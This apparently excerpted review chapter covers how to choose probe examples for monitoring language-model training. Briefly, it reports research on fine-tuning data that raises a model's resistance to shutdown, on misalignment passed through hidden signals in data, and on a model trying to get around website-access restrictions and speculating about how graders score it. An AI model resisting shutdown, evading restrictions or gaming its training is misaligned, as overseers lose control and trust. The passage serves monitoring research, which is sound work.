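Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets changed several behaviours and any of them counted as correct. Since 67% of the datasets in the study increased resistance to shutdown, someone who gave that answer every time would have done slightly better than the participants.

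The best way to compare people with language models is therefore to count only the behaviour that each dataset was designed to cause. By that measure, the participants were right 21% of the time and a leading language model 57%, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Developers would probably benefit from asking a language model which side effects to test for, but it will probably miss many of them.

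The system searched for datasets with such effects, so their large number does not mean that ordinary training data often have them. Many of the effects were small, and some disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the model again. The stronger judge had rescored stored answers instead of new ones, so this check could not filter out effects that came from chance in sampling the answers or in the training run. However, 72% of the datasets also raised the target behaviour in all five other models the researchers fine-tuned, which had up to 14 billion weights. The share was 53% for the datasets whose effects were hardest for the language models to guess.

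Sometimes the data may contain nothing that a reader could notice. In an experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed every sequence containing a number with known bad associations. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned.

Developers therefore need some probe examples that do not depend on what they have just added to the training data. Ye and colleagues used 75 to 96 prompts for each behaviour, so a set covering all eight would have between 600 and 770. That is few enough for a single training run, even if it was too many for the researchers to run on thousands of fine-tuned models. Deciding which behaviours to include is harder. Ye and colleagues consider the space of possible side effects too large to check completely.

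### When the reward rises and the answers get worse

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program or another model gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers follow the average reward because training produces it anyway. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about runs on one or a few processors, describes several ways this can mislead them.

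One model learned to answer questions with the help of a search tool. Its reward was the sum of several parts, for correct answers, use of the retrieved text, low cost and little repetition. The total looked healthy throughout, and the model improved on the other parts, but the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer fell. The following invented figures show how this can happen:

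| Part of the reward | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Use of retrieved text | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Low cost | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Total | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The sample was large enough, since every training answer contributed to the total reward. Adding different qualities together hid the change, much as averaging over examples can. Plotting the parts separately was enough to reveal it. Verma recommends recording each part of the reward along with the full transcript, so that developers can also look for behaviour that no part measures. Verma eventually changed the reward so that the model earned the extra parts only to the extent that its answer was correct.

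To look for changes outside the training task, Verma runs a small, fixed batch of neutral prompts through the model at intervals. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of a reference model, such as the starting model, and those of the current checkpoint. At one position in the text it is

KL = Σᵥ P(v) · ln(P(v) / Q(v))

where P(v) is the probability that the reference model gives to token v, Q(v) is the checkpoint's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise.

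The KL divergence from a reference model can reveal changes that don't affect the loss. Suppose the reference model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong tokens 0.4 and 0.1. At a later checkpoint, the two wrong tokens have swapped probabilities. The loss is still 0.69, because it depends only on the correct token, but the KL divergence is 0.42. The divergence is never negative, so changes on different prompts can't cancel in the average, whereas increases and decreases in loss can. Averaging still dilutes a change that affects only a few prompts.

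Verma argues that such measurements reveal changes in behaviour and in the model's internals that reward and loss do not, and says they add about 9% more computation in total. One example is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Training can collapse if the router's choices become unstable. Freezing the router and adding noise to it both prevented collapse, but accuracy on held-out problems was 0.555 with the frozen router and 0.650 with noise, and the two methods shifted the model's average activations in opposite directions from those of the starting model. Someone who checked only for collapse would have missed these differences.

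That comparison relies on activations and held-out accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence for the neutral prompts. Verma also cautions that a higher divergence shows only that the model has changed more, not whether it has become better or worse. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI intended to change the model's personality, so a large divergence would not have been surprising. To find the problem, someone would have had to read the prompts on which the two versions differed most.

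Other internal measures can raise false alarms. Verma stopped one run around step 50 because the model's output had too little entropy, meaning its token choices had become too predictable. After Verma resumed the run, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 0.586 at step 50 to 0.653 at step 70. A later table ranked the same run fourth of five by its highest training reward, partly because the log behind the table ended near step 49.

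The book also describes a 36-question test that was clearly too small, since its results changed order when Verma expanded it to 500 questions. For a score near 50%, the standard error is about 8.3 percentage points with 36 questions and 2.2 with 500. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 also includes a small test, in which attackers had up to 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios to make the model follow malicious instructions. When Anthropic added safeguards, the share of scenarios with a successful attack seemed to rise from 50% to 57%, but only because one scenario went from no successes in 200 attempts to one.

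### What Anthropic samples during training

Developers can search transcripts from reinforcement learning for unexpected behaviour. Anthropic calls these transcripts its most abundant source of data when it begins to study a new model. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, the company tested snapshots throughout post-training (the stage after the initial training on text) and automatically screened "a significant fraction" of the reinforcement-learning transcripts. It also generated tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts for targeted tests. Experts sampled hundreds or thousands of transcripts "by a variety of means" and read them.

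Anthropic used a similar approach for its more capable model Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, an online summary of the company's report on that model, describes a system that periodically sampled post-training transcripts. The system checked the model's activations for features associated with reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), deception and other concerns. Anthropic also found errors in its own training, monitoring and evaluation processes while developing the model, so developers need to check the monitoring too.

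The chance of missing a behaviour depends on how many independent transcripts are screened and how reliably the screening recognises the behaviour, so a phrase such as "a significant fraction" is not enough to calculate it. Anthropic monitors most of the internal traffic for Opus 4.8 and gives a more useful figure. In fewer than 0.01% of completions, the model tried to get around a restriction on which websites it could reach. At that rate, a person who read 1,000 random completions would probably see no such attempt, whereas an automatic screener can cover far more.

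Training transcripts also show the model only on training tasks, so in the insecure-code experiment they would have contained only code. Anthropic therefore also runs separate tests, which do not reuse the prompts or detailed scenarios from training, and collects comments from people who try snapshots of the model. Some of these users reported that the model kept telling them to go to bed, which few developers would have thought to test. Anthropic notes that some of the comments conflict with its measurements. OpenAI faced a similar conflict before it released the GPT-4o update.

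The trend that most concerned Anthropic during the training of Opus 4.8 was that the model increasingly speculated in its written reasoning about how graders would score its work. Anthropic found no increase in unwanted behaviour as a result. Before publication, it asked Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the findings with internal discussions. Mythos Preview replied that the draft should say more clearly that no test specifically looked for training-gaming, in which a model adapts its behaviour to how its training is scored. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this.

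## Can the sample be built around known kinds of example and known skills?

Developers who suspect that a model's behaviour might change on a particular kind of example can use stratified sampling to make sure the probe set includes that kind. They divide the population into groups, called strata, and draw a set number of examples from each, so every listed group appears. They still have to choose the groups, which is the harder decision, and decide how many examples to draw from each.

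### Dividing a budget among groups

Let W_h be the share of the population that belongs to group h, and let S_h be the standard deviation, within that group, of the change in loss between two checkpoints. A developer draws n_h examples from each group and estimates the overall average by weighting each group's average by its share. The variance of that estimate is

Var = Σ_h W_h² · S_h² / n_h

For a fixed total of n examples, the variance is smallest when

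n_h = n · W_h · S_h / Σ_j W_j · S_j

Statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. It gives more examples to large groups and to groups whose examples vary a lot. If all groups vary equally, each gets examples in proportion to its size, which is called proportional allocation.

Suppose a developer has 3,000 examples to divide among web text (90% of the population), code (9.9%) and Urdu translation (0.1%). The standard deviation is 0.3 nats for web text and 0.6 for the other two. The last column of the table gives the average shift within the Urdu group that the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting. As before, this shift is 2.8 standard errors.

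| Allocation | Web text | Code | Urdu translation | Standard error of the overall average | Detectable shift in Urdu translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2,700 | 297 | 3 | 0.0062 | 0.97 |
| Neyman | 2,455 | 540 | 5 | 0.0060 | 0.75 |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0087 | 0.05 |
| Neyman with a minimum of 200 | 2,295 | 505 | 200 | 0.0062 | 0.12 |

Neyman allocation gives Urdu translation only five examples because the group contributes a thousandth of the overall average. This is the right choice for estimating that average, but it makes a change in Urdu translation very hard for the developer to detect. The figures of 0.97 and 0.75 are probably optimistic, since the bell-curve formula is unreliable for so few examples.

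A developer who wants to detect a shift of d in any group can apply the earlier power formula to each group separately, which gives

n_h = 7.84 · S_h² / d²

The number of examples needed from a group does not depend on the group's share of the data. To detect a shift of 0.1 nats, the developer needs about 71 examples of web text and 282 each of code and Urdu translation, or 635 in all. With many groups, the correction for multiple comparisons raises these numbers. For 1,000 groups, they roughly triple.

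The last row of the table is a compromise that sets a minimum of 200 examples per group. Compared with pure Neyman allocation, it raises the standard error of the overall average by only about 3% and lowers the detectable shift in Urdu translation from 0.75 to 0.12. Survey statisticians face the same choice when a national survey also has to describe small regions. *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, a paper in Statistics Canada's journal, gives an example with Swiss cantons. Limiting the relative error in every canton to 8% significantly reduced the largest error, with little loss on the survey's overall objective.

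Researchers who test AI models mostly use Neyman allocation for its original purpose. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) sorts test questions into five groups by how uncertain a stand-in model is about them, then uses an approximation of Neyman's rule to decide how many to label from each. This reduced the mean squared error of the estimated score to about 84% of that of simple random sampling, so a random sample would need roughly a fifth more questions to be as accurate. Equal and proportional allocation reduced it only to about 91%.

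When the aim is to detect changes, Neyman allocation can do worse than neglect a small group. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses it to decide which outputs people should grade. In one data set, the human grades didn't vary at all in five groups, so the method moved labels from them to groups where the grades differed. But scores also don't vary in a group of questions that a half-trained model always gets wrong, and a new skill may first appear there. A developer who allocated examples by how much scores currently vary would remove the questions that could reveal that skill.

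The spread within each group is also unknown at first. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes estimating it while sampling, but in a training run the spread may change by the next checkpoint. A fixed minimum number of examples per group avoids this problem.

### Images with known defects

Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022), in *Metadata Archaeology*, provide an early example of a curated probe set. They wanted to find mislabelled, damaged and unusual images in training sets too large for anyone to inspect. They expected a model to learn different kinds of image at different speeds, so that an image's loss curve would indicate which kind it was. To learn what the curves look like, they made groups of images whose kind they already knew:

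- **Typical** images have the highest consistency scores. These scores, from earlier work, estimate how well models classify an image after training on other images from the same source.
- **Atypical** images have the lowest consistency scores.
- **Mislabelled** images are random images whose labels the researchers replaced with random ones.
- **Corrupted** images are random images with added noise. The researchers added as much as they could while keeping most of the images recognisable to people.

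The researchers used similar recipes for other groups, such as pure noise with random labels. Nobody had to label anything by hand. They put each group's 250 examples into the training set because the loss can follow a different course on images outside it.

They recorded the loss on every image after each epoch, a full pass through the data. To classify an unknown image, they found the 20 probe examples whose lists of losses were closest to its own by Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences). The estimated probability of each kind is its share of those 20. If 14 are mislabelled images and six are atypical ones, the estimated probability that the unknown image is mislabelled is 70%.

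Siddiqui and colleagues tested this on another 250 examples of each kind. On the four kinds with the most distinct curves, the method was right about 82% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to about 78% when they added two kinds that were hard to tell apart. Models learned typical images fastest and images with random labels slowest, and the order of the groups was stable throughout training.

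The method was also useful for other tasks:

- To correct wrong labels, they replaced part of each suspect label with the model's own prediction. When most of the labels were wrong, this gave 59% accuracy on the image test CIFAR-10, compared with 47% for a specialised method. On the harder CIFAR-100, it gave 16.5% compared with 6.5%.
- To speed up training, they selected images that the model had not yet learned but whose curves resembled those of correctly labelled images. On a data set of clothing photographs with many wrong labels, training was about ten times faster than with random selection.
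- To find images from minority groups, such as birds photographed against an unusual background, they compared curves with those of known minority examples. This worked as well as or better than an earlier method that required a second training run. For this task they used a full validation set instead of 250 examples per group.

The groups can be useful for monitoring even without the classification step. A model can't predict a random label from the image, so it has to memorise the label. When the loss on the mislabelled group falls, the developer knows that the model is memorising. The aggregate loss would barely change, because 250 mislabelled examples are only 0.02% of ImageNet's training set of about 1.28 million images.

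Siddiqui and colleagues tested only images and left other kinds of data for future work. In 2024, Anwar and colleagues proposed extending the approach to language models, but there appears to be no published version of the full method for language-model training. Some work comes close. In 2020, Swayamdipta and colleagues used the mean and variance of a language classifier's confidence during training to find easy, hard and confusing examples. Kangaslahti and colleagues clustered tokens by their loss curves, as described earlier, but did not compare them with groups of known kinds.

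A language version could include common facts, rare facts, false statements and text with random typing errors. Pretraining often uses most of the text only once, so the developer would measure losses at saved checkpoints instead of after each epoch. The developer would also have to choose between training on the probe examples, as Siddiqui and colleagues did, and holding them out of training as a clean test.

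The classification step assigns a completely new kind of example to one of the known kinds, because every image has 20 nearest curves even if none is close. This weakness would matter more for language than for images. A developer could flag examples that are far from every known curve, but Siddiqui and colleagues did not test this. They also warn that the method can't distinguish two kinds of example with similar curves.

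### Several responses to the same prompt

For a language model, the developer can also vary the response while keeping the prompt the same. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Ren, 2025), uses this approach to study fine-tuning. Ren took 5,000 examples from each of two public data sets in which every prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected response. The models were from the Pythia and Qwen families and had about 400 million to 3 billion weights.

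For the probe set, Ren chose 500 of the training prompts and collected 14 types of response to each. They fall into three broad groups:

| Group | Types of response |
|---|---|
| Relevant answers | The preferred response; the rejected response; three rephrasings of each; the model's own answer before fine-tuning |
| Fluent but irrelevant text | The preferred response to another training prompt; the preferred response to a test prompt; a random English sentence |
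| Ungrammatical text | The words of the preferred response in random order; the words of a random sentence in random order |

One rephrasing keeps the meaning but changes the form, and another does the reverse. Ren then tracked the model's log-probability for each type of response during training, averaged over the 500 prompts. A second probe set uses test prompts, so neither its prompts nor its responses appear in training. Comparing the two sets helps separate the effects of training directly on a response from effects that spread to responses outside the training data.

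Ren first studied supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the preferred responses. As expected, the probability of these responses rose throughout. The probability of the rephrasings rose at first, then fell as the model fitted the exact wording more closely. Scrambled text became steadily less likely.

Surprisingly, the probability of the preferred response to a different training prompt kept rising, even though it was the wrong answer to the prompt in question. By contrast, the probability of a preferred response from the test set rose and then fell. The model was learning to produce the answers in its training data partly regardless of the question. Ren hypothesizes that this could explain one kind of hallucination, in which a model uses a fact or phrase from one context in another.

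The probe set was most informative for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected responses together. For a prompt with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the loss is

L = −ln σ( β · [ ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here π is the probability given by the current model, π₀ the probability given by the starting model, β a positive constant, and σ the S-shaped function from the earlier formulas. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can improve while both become less likely. The following figures are invented, with β = 0.1:

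| | Start | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the preferred response | −100 | −110 |
| Log-probability of the rejected response | −100 | −140 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.05 |

The loss has fallen by more than nine tenths, but the model is now about 22,000 times less likely to give the preferred response.

Ren observed this pattern in real training runs, where the probabilities of both responses eventually fell. Other researchers had already reported this, and a developer can see it by plotting the two probabilities separately. By measuring the additional response types, Ren found that the fall was much wider. Rephrasings, irrelevant answers and scrambled text all became less likely, most of them much faster than in supervised fine-tuning at the same learning rate.

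Since probabilities add up to one, something else had to become more likely. Ren built one more sequence by taking the model's most probable token at each position in the preferred response. The probability of this sequence rose during DPO. Ren calls this the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of an already unlikely response, most of the lost probability goes to whatever was already most likely. This may explain why models sometimes become repetitive after DPO.

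Based on this diagnosis, Ren trained the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before starting DPO, to make the rejected ones less unlikely. After four rounds of DPO, ChatGPT judged this model's answers better than those of a model trained the usual way 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. Before DPO, both figures were about 47%.

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) uses the same design for programming. Its probe set has 500 training examples with several variants of each response, and the researchers measured the model on all of them every 100 updates. The results were consistent with Ren's.

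These probe sets are small, with about 7,000 responses in Ren's first one. They cover types of response systematically but not types of prompt, since Ren drew the 500 prompts at random. Every curve is an average over those prompts, so a change that affected only medical questions, for example, could still go unnoticed.

### Finding groups that a model learns as a unit

Ren chose the response types by judgement. Developers who want to divide examples by skill need a way to test whether a proposed group corresponds to something the model learns. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) provide one in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*. They define a skill as a unit of behaviour with an associated set of data, such that training on some of the data improves the model's performance, on average, on the rest.

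Skills can also depend on each other. Chen and colleagues draw an arrow from skill A to skill B if a model trained on an equal mixture of A and B learns B with no more total data, including the data for A, than a model trained on B alone. A set of skills and arrows is useful for their purpose only if some pairs are connected and others are not.

To find the arrows, they train a model on each skill alone and on each pair of skills, for the same number of steps each time. There is an arrow from A to B if the loss on B is lower after training on the pair than after training on B alone. For the 23 task categories in one of their experiments, this would take 276 training runs. They also have a version that uses less compute, in which they train the model briefly on each skill and check which other skills' losses fall. This takes 23 short runs. Developers can also measure the arrows on a small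 model and use them for a larger one.

They tried this on three collections of text, each with an existing set of labels:

| Collection | Labels used as skills | Share of possible arrows found |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, a set of instructions | Type of instruction | 97.4% |
| Natural Instructions, a set of language tasks | Task category | 42.7% |
| Pile of Law, a set of legal texts | Source | 3.9% |

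Training on examples with almost any one of the Alpaca labels helped with almost all the others, although the labels look like sensible categories. Dividing the data by these labels was therefore hardly better than random selection, and improved the loss on each group by an average of only 0.007.

In Natural Instructions, Spanish accounts for 5% of the data and question writing for 4%. Writing questions in Spanish, one of the rare combinations discussed earlier, makes up only 0.2%, as expected if the two were independent. Chen and colleagues trained one model only on writing Spanish questions and another on equal parts of writing and answering questions in Spanish and English. The second model had a 4.1% lower loss on writing Spanish questions, even though it saw only a quarter as many examples of that task.

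Chen and colleagues then used the arrows to choose training data. Skill-stratified sampling draws equally from every relevant skill. The full method, Skill-it, adjusts the mixture during training and gives more weight to skills that the model hasn't learned yet and to skills that help with them. On an artificial reasoning task, Skill-it raised accuracy by about 36 percentage points over random selection. On Natural Instructions, it lowered the loss on a target skill by up to 13.6% compared with training on that skill alone. When they used it to choose the mixture of sources for further training of a model with 3 billion weights, one billion tokens gave higher accuracy than three billion tokens drawn equally from all sources.

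Skill-it selects training data, and Chen and colleagues did not test it for choosing probe examples, but some of it should still carry over. Their definition of a skill lets a developer check a proposed group by training on half of its examples and measuring the loss on the other half. Skill-stratified sampling is the same as equal allocation. Their results also illustrate why it helps to report each group separately. In an experiment with three-digit addition, random selection seemed competitive at first glance, but the model had failed to learn the units digit.

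The arrows are less directly useful. If training on A helps with B, the two skills are related, but their losses may still change at different times. The arrows also show only where training on one skill helps another, while a developer worried about side effects needs to know which skills get worse when the model trains on something else. The less compute-intensive procedure could provide this, since it already measures the loss on every other skill.

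Chen and colleagues also tried to recover skills without labels, using the artificial reasoning task, which has five known skills. Clustering examples by their losses during ten training runs put 61% of them in the right group, compared with at most 39% when clustering by embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's content). Similar content is therefore a poor guide to which examples a model learns together, at least on this task. Candidate groups can also come from clustering by gradients or by decomposed loss, as in earlier sections.

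### Monitoring by capability category

Developers usually group published benchmarks into broad categories. *MobileLLM-R2* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Meta did this for a model with 2.5 billion weights, meant to run on phones. They used 20 benchmarks in six categories: four each for knowledge, science, common sense and code, and two each for mathematics and reasoning. To compare candidate training mixtures, they averaged the scores within each category and then averaged the six results. The categories therefore count equally however many benchmarks they contain, so each mathematics benchmark counts twice as much as each knowledge benchmark.

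Even when each category has equal weight, the average can hide a change. If the score on one of the four code benchmarks falls by 12 percentage points, the code average falls by three points and the overall average by only half a point.

The team wanted to know when further pretraining would stop improving the finished model's ability to use tools. The average of the six categories could keep rising after that point, so they used it only to compare mixtures at the same training step. To follow a single run, they built a "readiness predictor".

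They took a checkpoint every 50,000 steps, gave each the same additional training, and measured how well the result could call external tools. They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear formula that keeps the weights small, to predict this score from the 20 benchmark results and one further measure, called sampling lift:

sampling lift = pass@16 − pass@1

Pass@1 is the success rate with one attempt per problem, and pass@16 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 16 attempts. The lift is the difference between them, so a model that solves 30% of problems on the first attempt and 55% within 16 has a lift of 25 percentage points. Late in training, pass@1 kept improving while pass@16 levelled off or fell, and further training then brought smaller gains.

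The team fitted the formula only to checkpoints before step 500,000, and its predictions tracked the measured scores of later checkpoints. Code benchmarks had the largest share of the weight, at 37.7%, compared with one sixth under equal weighting. But if all the checkpoints came from one run, fewer than ten were used to fit a formula with 21 inputs, so the exact weights are probably unreliable. The formula also predicts only one ability, so the prediction might hardly change if a model lost common sense but not tool use.

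The team used the same benchmarks to help choose the training mixture. They removed documents that overlapped with the benchmarks, which prevents the model from memorising answers, but the mixture can still favour what the benchmarks measure. The benchmarks are therefore less informative about abilities outside the list.

### How many kinds of example are enough?

A developer with a fixed budget can include a few examples of many kinds, or more examples of fewer kinds. There is little direct evidence on which works better for probe sets, but researchers have studied a similar problem for activation probes, which are small classifiers. It matters which kinds of example these classifiers are trained on.

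In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (October 2026), Checkervarty compared activation probes for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. For each concept, language models wrote between 10 and 590 training conversations. Checkervarty tested the resulting probes on 14 sets of conversations, each of a different kind. The kinds for instruction-following included needless refusals and replies that ignored a newly supplied document.

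The main measure was the number of training conversations needed to reach half of the eventual improvement. The median was 22 for the high-stakes and harm classifiers, but 164 for instruction-following. To check whether instruction-following is just harder to recognise, Checkervarty trained and tested classifiers on a single kind of conversation. The number fell to about 7 for high-stakes and harm and about 11 for instruction-following, so most of the difference disappeared.

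The difference came mainly from how well one kind of example substituted for another. Checkervarty measured this by training a classifier on one kind and testing it on the others. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Concept | Score on other kinds | Share of the improvement that remains without the tested kind |
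|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.98 | 95% |
| Harm | 0.86 | 90% |
| Instruction-following | 0.80 | About two thirds |

Checkervarty attributes 79% of the gap in data needs between instruction-following and the other two concepts to this difference in coverage, or 66% with real conversations instead of generated ones. A rough formula estimates how much larger a mixed training set has to be than a set of one kind:

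R = 1 + 2 · (K − 1) · (1 − T)

K is the number of kinds and T is the score on other kinds. If one kind fully substitutes for another, T and R are both 1. If T is at chance, R equals K, and every kind needs its own full supply of examples. For instruction-following, where K = 6 and T = 0.80, the formula gives 3, while the measured value was about 5. The formula was within a factor of two of the measured value on most of the test sets.

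A developer couldn't have predicted these differences by reading the conversations. The four high-stakes kinds looked as different from each other as the six instruction-following kinds did, and the average directions of their activations were just as distinct. Chen and colleagues similarly found that the Alpaca labels separated examples that the model didn't learn separately.

The parallel with probe sets is imperfect because Checkervarty studied examples for training a classifier on a fixed model, whereas probe examples measure a model that is changing. Two kinds of conversation might be interchangeable for training the classifier, yet the model's behaviour on them might change at different times during training. The study also covers only three concepts. It still suggests a sensible default of starting with a few examples of every kind the developer can name, and merging kinds only after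 measurements show that the model's behaviour on them changes together.

### Skills that nobody listed

Stratified sampling can guarantee examples only for the groups on the list. A skill nobody has thought of has no group, and a larger budget for the existing groups won't add one. Unanticipated behaviours include the Anthropic model telling users to go to bed and the hard-to-guess side effects that Ye and colleagues studied.

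A list can also include a skill under a label that is too broad. If a group called "addition" mixes sums with and without carries, its average will dilute a change that affects only carrying. Looking at individual examples or splitting the group would help, but the developer first has to suspect that the group is mixed.

A developer can partly guard against missing unlisted skills by adding a group for everything that fits no other group and sampling it at random. Suppose the listed groups cover 60% of the population and the developer draws 1,000 examples from the other 40%. If an unlisted skill appears in one example in 1,000 overall, it appears in one in 400 of the remainder. The chance of missing it is then 8%, compared with 37% for 1,000 random examples from the whole population. This works only if the developer can tell which examples belong to the listed groups and if the skill is common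 enough for a random sample to find. The chance of missing a skill ten times rarer is 78%.

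## Can a small set of test items stand in for a large one?

A developer can also choose probe examples by how earlier models did on them, without first listing the kinds of example that matter. If earlier models nearly always got two questions (usually called items) both right or both wrong, the second adds little information and the developer can drop it. Researchers have shrunk tests this way from thousands of items to a hundred or fewer. These small sets can estimate a model's overall score with little compute, but they are much less reliable when a model changes in a way that no earlier model did.

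### Items that predict other items

Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, ran 87 combinations of model and prompt on six classification tests and recorded the probability each gave to the correct answer. For many pairs of items, these probabilities rose and fell together from one model to the next. An algorithm called k-medoids then picked a few items, called anchor points, so that every remaining item correlated as strongly as possible with one of them. A new model answers only the anchor points, and its score is

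score = (N₁ · q₁ + N₂ · q₂ + … + N_B · q_B) / N

where qᵢ is the probability it gives to the correct answer on anchor point i, Nᵢ is the number of items that anchor point represents, and N is the size of the whole test. With 1 to 30 anchor points, this ranked models more accurately than a random sample of the same size. On one test of 872 items, 30 anchor points were enough to predict a new model's answers to the other 842, with 92% agreement.

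The method works only if new models follow the correlations found in the old ones. Vivek and colleagues warn that they don't always. For example, correlations among models of the BERT family, an older type of language model, carried over poorly to other families.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams. They model the probability that a language model answers an item correctly as

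P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α · θ − β)))

- θ is a list of numbers for the model's abilities, which nobody observes directly.
- α is a list of the same length, which states how much the item depends on each ability. The product α · θ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.
- β is the item's difficulty.

Suppose a model has abilities of 2 and 1, and an item has α = (1, 0.2) and β = 1.2. Then α · θ is 2.2 and P is 0.73. The researchers estimated all these numbers together from a table of past models' right and wrong answers. They then grouped items with similar α and β and kept one from each group. They can estimate a new model's θ from its answers to those items, and use θ to predict its answers to the rest.

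Maia Polo and colleagues used data from 395 models on a public leaderboard, with three quarters of the models for fitting. With 100 of the roughly 14,000 MMLU items, the average error was about two percentage points, even for models newer than those used for fitting. By comparison, 100 random items would give an average error of about 3.8 points for a model that scores 65%, and reducing that to 1.9 would take about 400 items. On 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology or finance, errors grew noticeably when the researchers grouped items by raw patterns of right and wrong answers, but only slightly when they grouped them by α and β. They expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions while answering complicated ones, and recommend refreshing the items regularly.

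### Different items for each checkpoint

A fixed set of 100 items has to serve both an early checkpoint that knows almost nothing and a late one that gets most items right. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, instead choose items separately for each checkpoint, as some computerised exams do for each candidate. They use a simpler formula with one ability per test:

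P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has an even chance of answering correctly. The discrimination a, always positive, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. The value of an item for estimating θ is its Fisher information:

I = a² · P · (1 − P)

The standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Suppose a checkpoint has an ability of 3 and every item has a = 1. An item with difficulty 3 gives P = 0.5 and I = 0.25. For an item with difficulty 0, P is 0.95 and I is only 0.045, because the checkpoint will almost certainly get it right. To reach a standard error of 0.3, the developer needs about 44 items with difficulty 3 or about 246 with difficulty 0.

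The procedure starts with the same item for every checkpoint. After each answer, it re-estimates θ and selects the unused item with the most information, until it reaches the chosen number of items. Early checkpoints therefore get mostly easy items, and later ones get harder items.

Hofmann and colleagues fitted the item parameters to 102 models and tested the method with six benchmarks on six other training runs, each with 61 to 94 checkpoints. They compared it with random items scored by accuracy, and with random items whose results were converted to an ability score. In the table, variation is the total distance a training curve moves up and down, divided by its net change over the run, so a curve that only rises scores about 1. Rank distance measures how well a result on one test predicts the model's rank on another test of the same ability. Lower is better for both measures.

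| Method | Variation, 10 items | 100 items | 500 items | Rank distance, 10 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random items, ability score | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive items, ability score | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

With 100 or more items, switching to an ability score mainly improved the rank predictions, and choosing items adaptively mainly smoothed the curves. A fixed set does not get this smoothing. The 100-item sets from *tinyBenchmarks* predicted ranks well but had a variation of 30.5, compared with 19.8 for 100 random items, so they are a poor choice for following a training run.

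Adaptive choice also avoided mislabelled questions, which usually have low discrimination. On average, a set of 100 random MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, one model's accuracy on 500 random items levelled off over the last 30% of training, while its ability score on adaptive items kept rising. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same selection rule to safety tests.

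However, the features that make the curves smooth can also hide changes. The procedure rarely gives a capable checkpoint easy items, so a developer could easily miss the loss of a basic skill. Because *a* is always positive, the formula can't represent an item on which better models do worse, like the Dalmatian photograph described earlier. An item that depends on a skill unrelated to general ability will have low discrimination, just as a mislabelled one does, and the procedure will avoid both. Different checkpoints also answer different items, so the developer can't compare them answer by answer.

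The method also can't predict which of the hardest items a stronger model should solve first, because it gives the same maximum difficulty to every item that none of the 102 models solved. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the parameters regularly with newer models.

### Which tests separate models reliably?

A developer can also keep whole tests or subtests and drop those whose scores are mostly noise. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose a ratio for this purpose:

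signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, over a group of comparable models

noise = standard deviation / average score, over the last few checkpoints of one run

If comparable models score between 40% and 50%, and a single run's score varies around 45% with a standard deviation of one point, then the signal is 0.22, the noise is 0.022 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 10.

Developers often train small models on several candidate data sets and use the best data set for a large model. The researchers checked whether a test's signal-to-noise ratio predicts how reliable this choice is. They took models trained on 25 different data sets and counted how often the smaller models ranked a pair of data sets in the same order as models with about a billion weights. Across tests, the ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with this agreement. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with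 it.

Dropping subtests sometimes helped. The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios had a better ratio together than all 57 did, and using only those 16 raised agreement between small and large models by 2.6 percentage points. Ten of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions had errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

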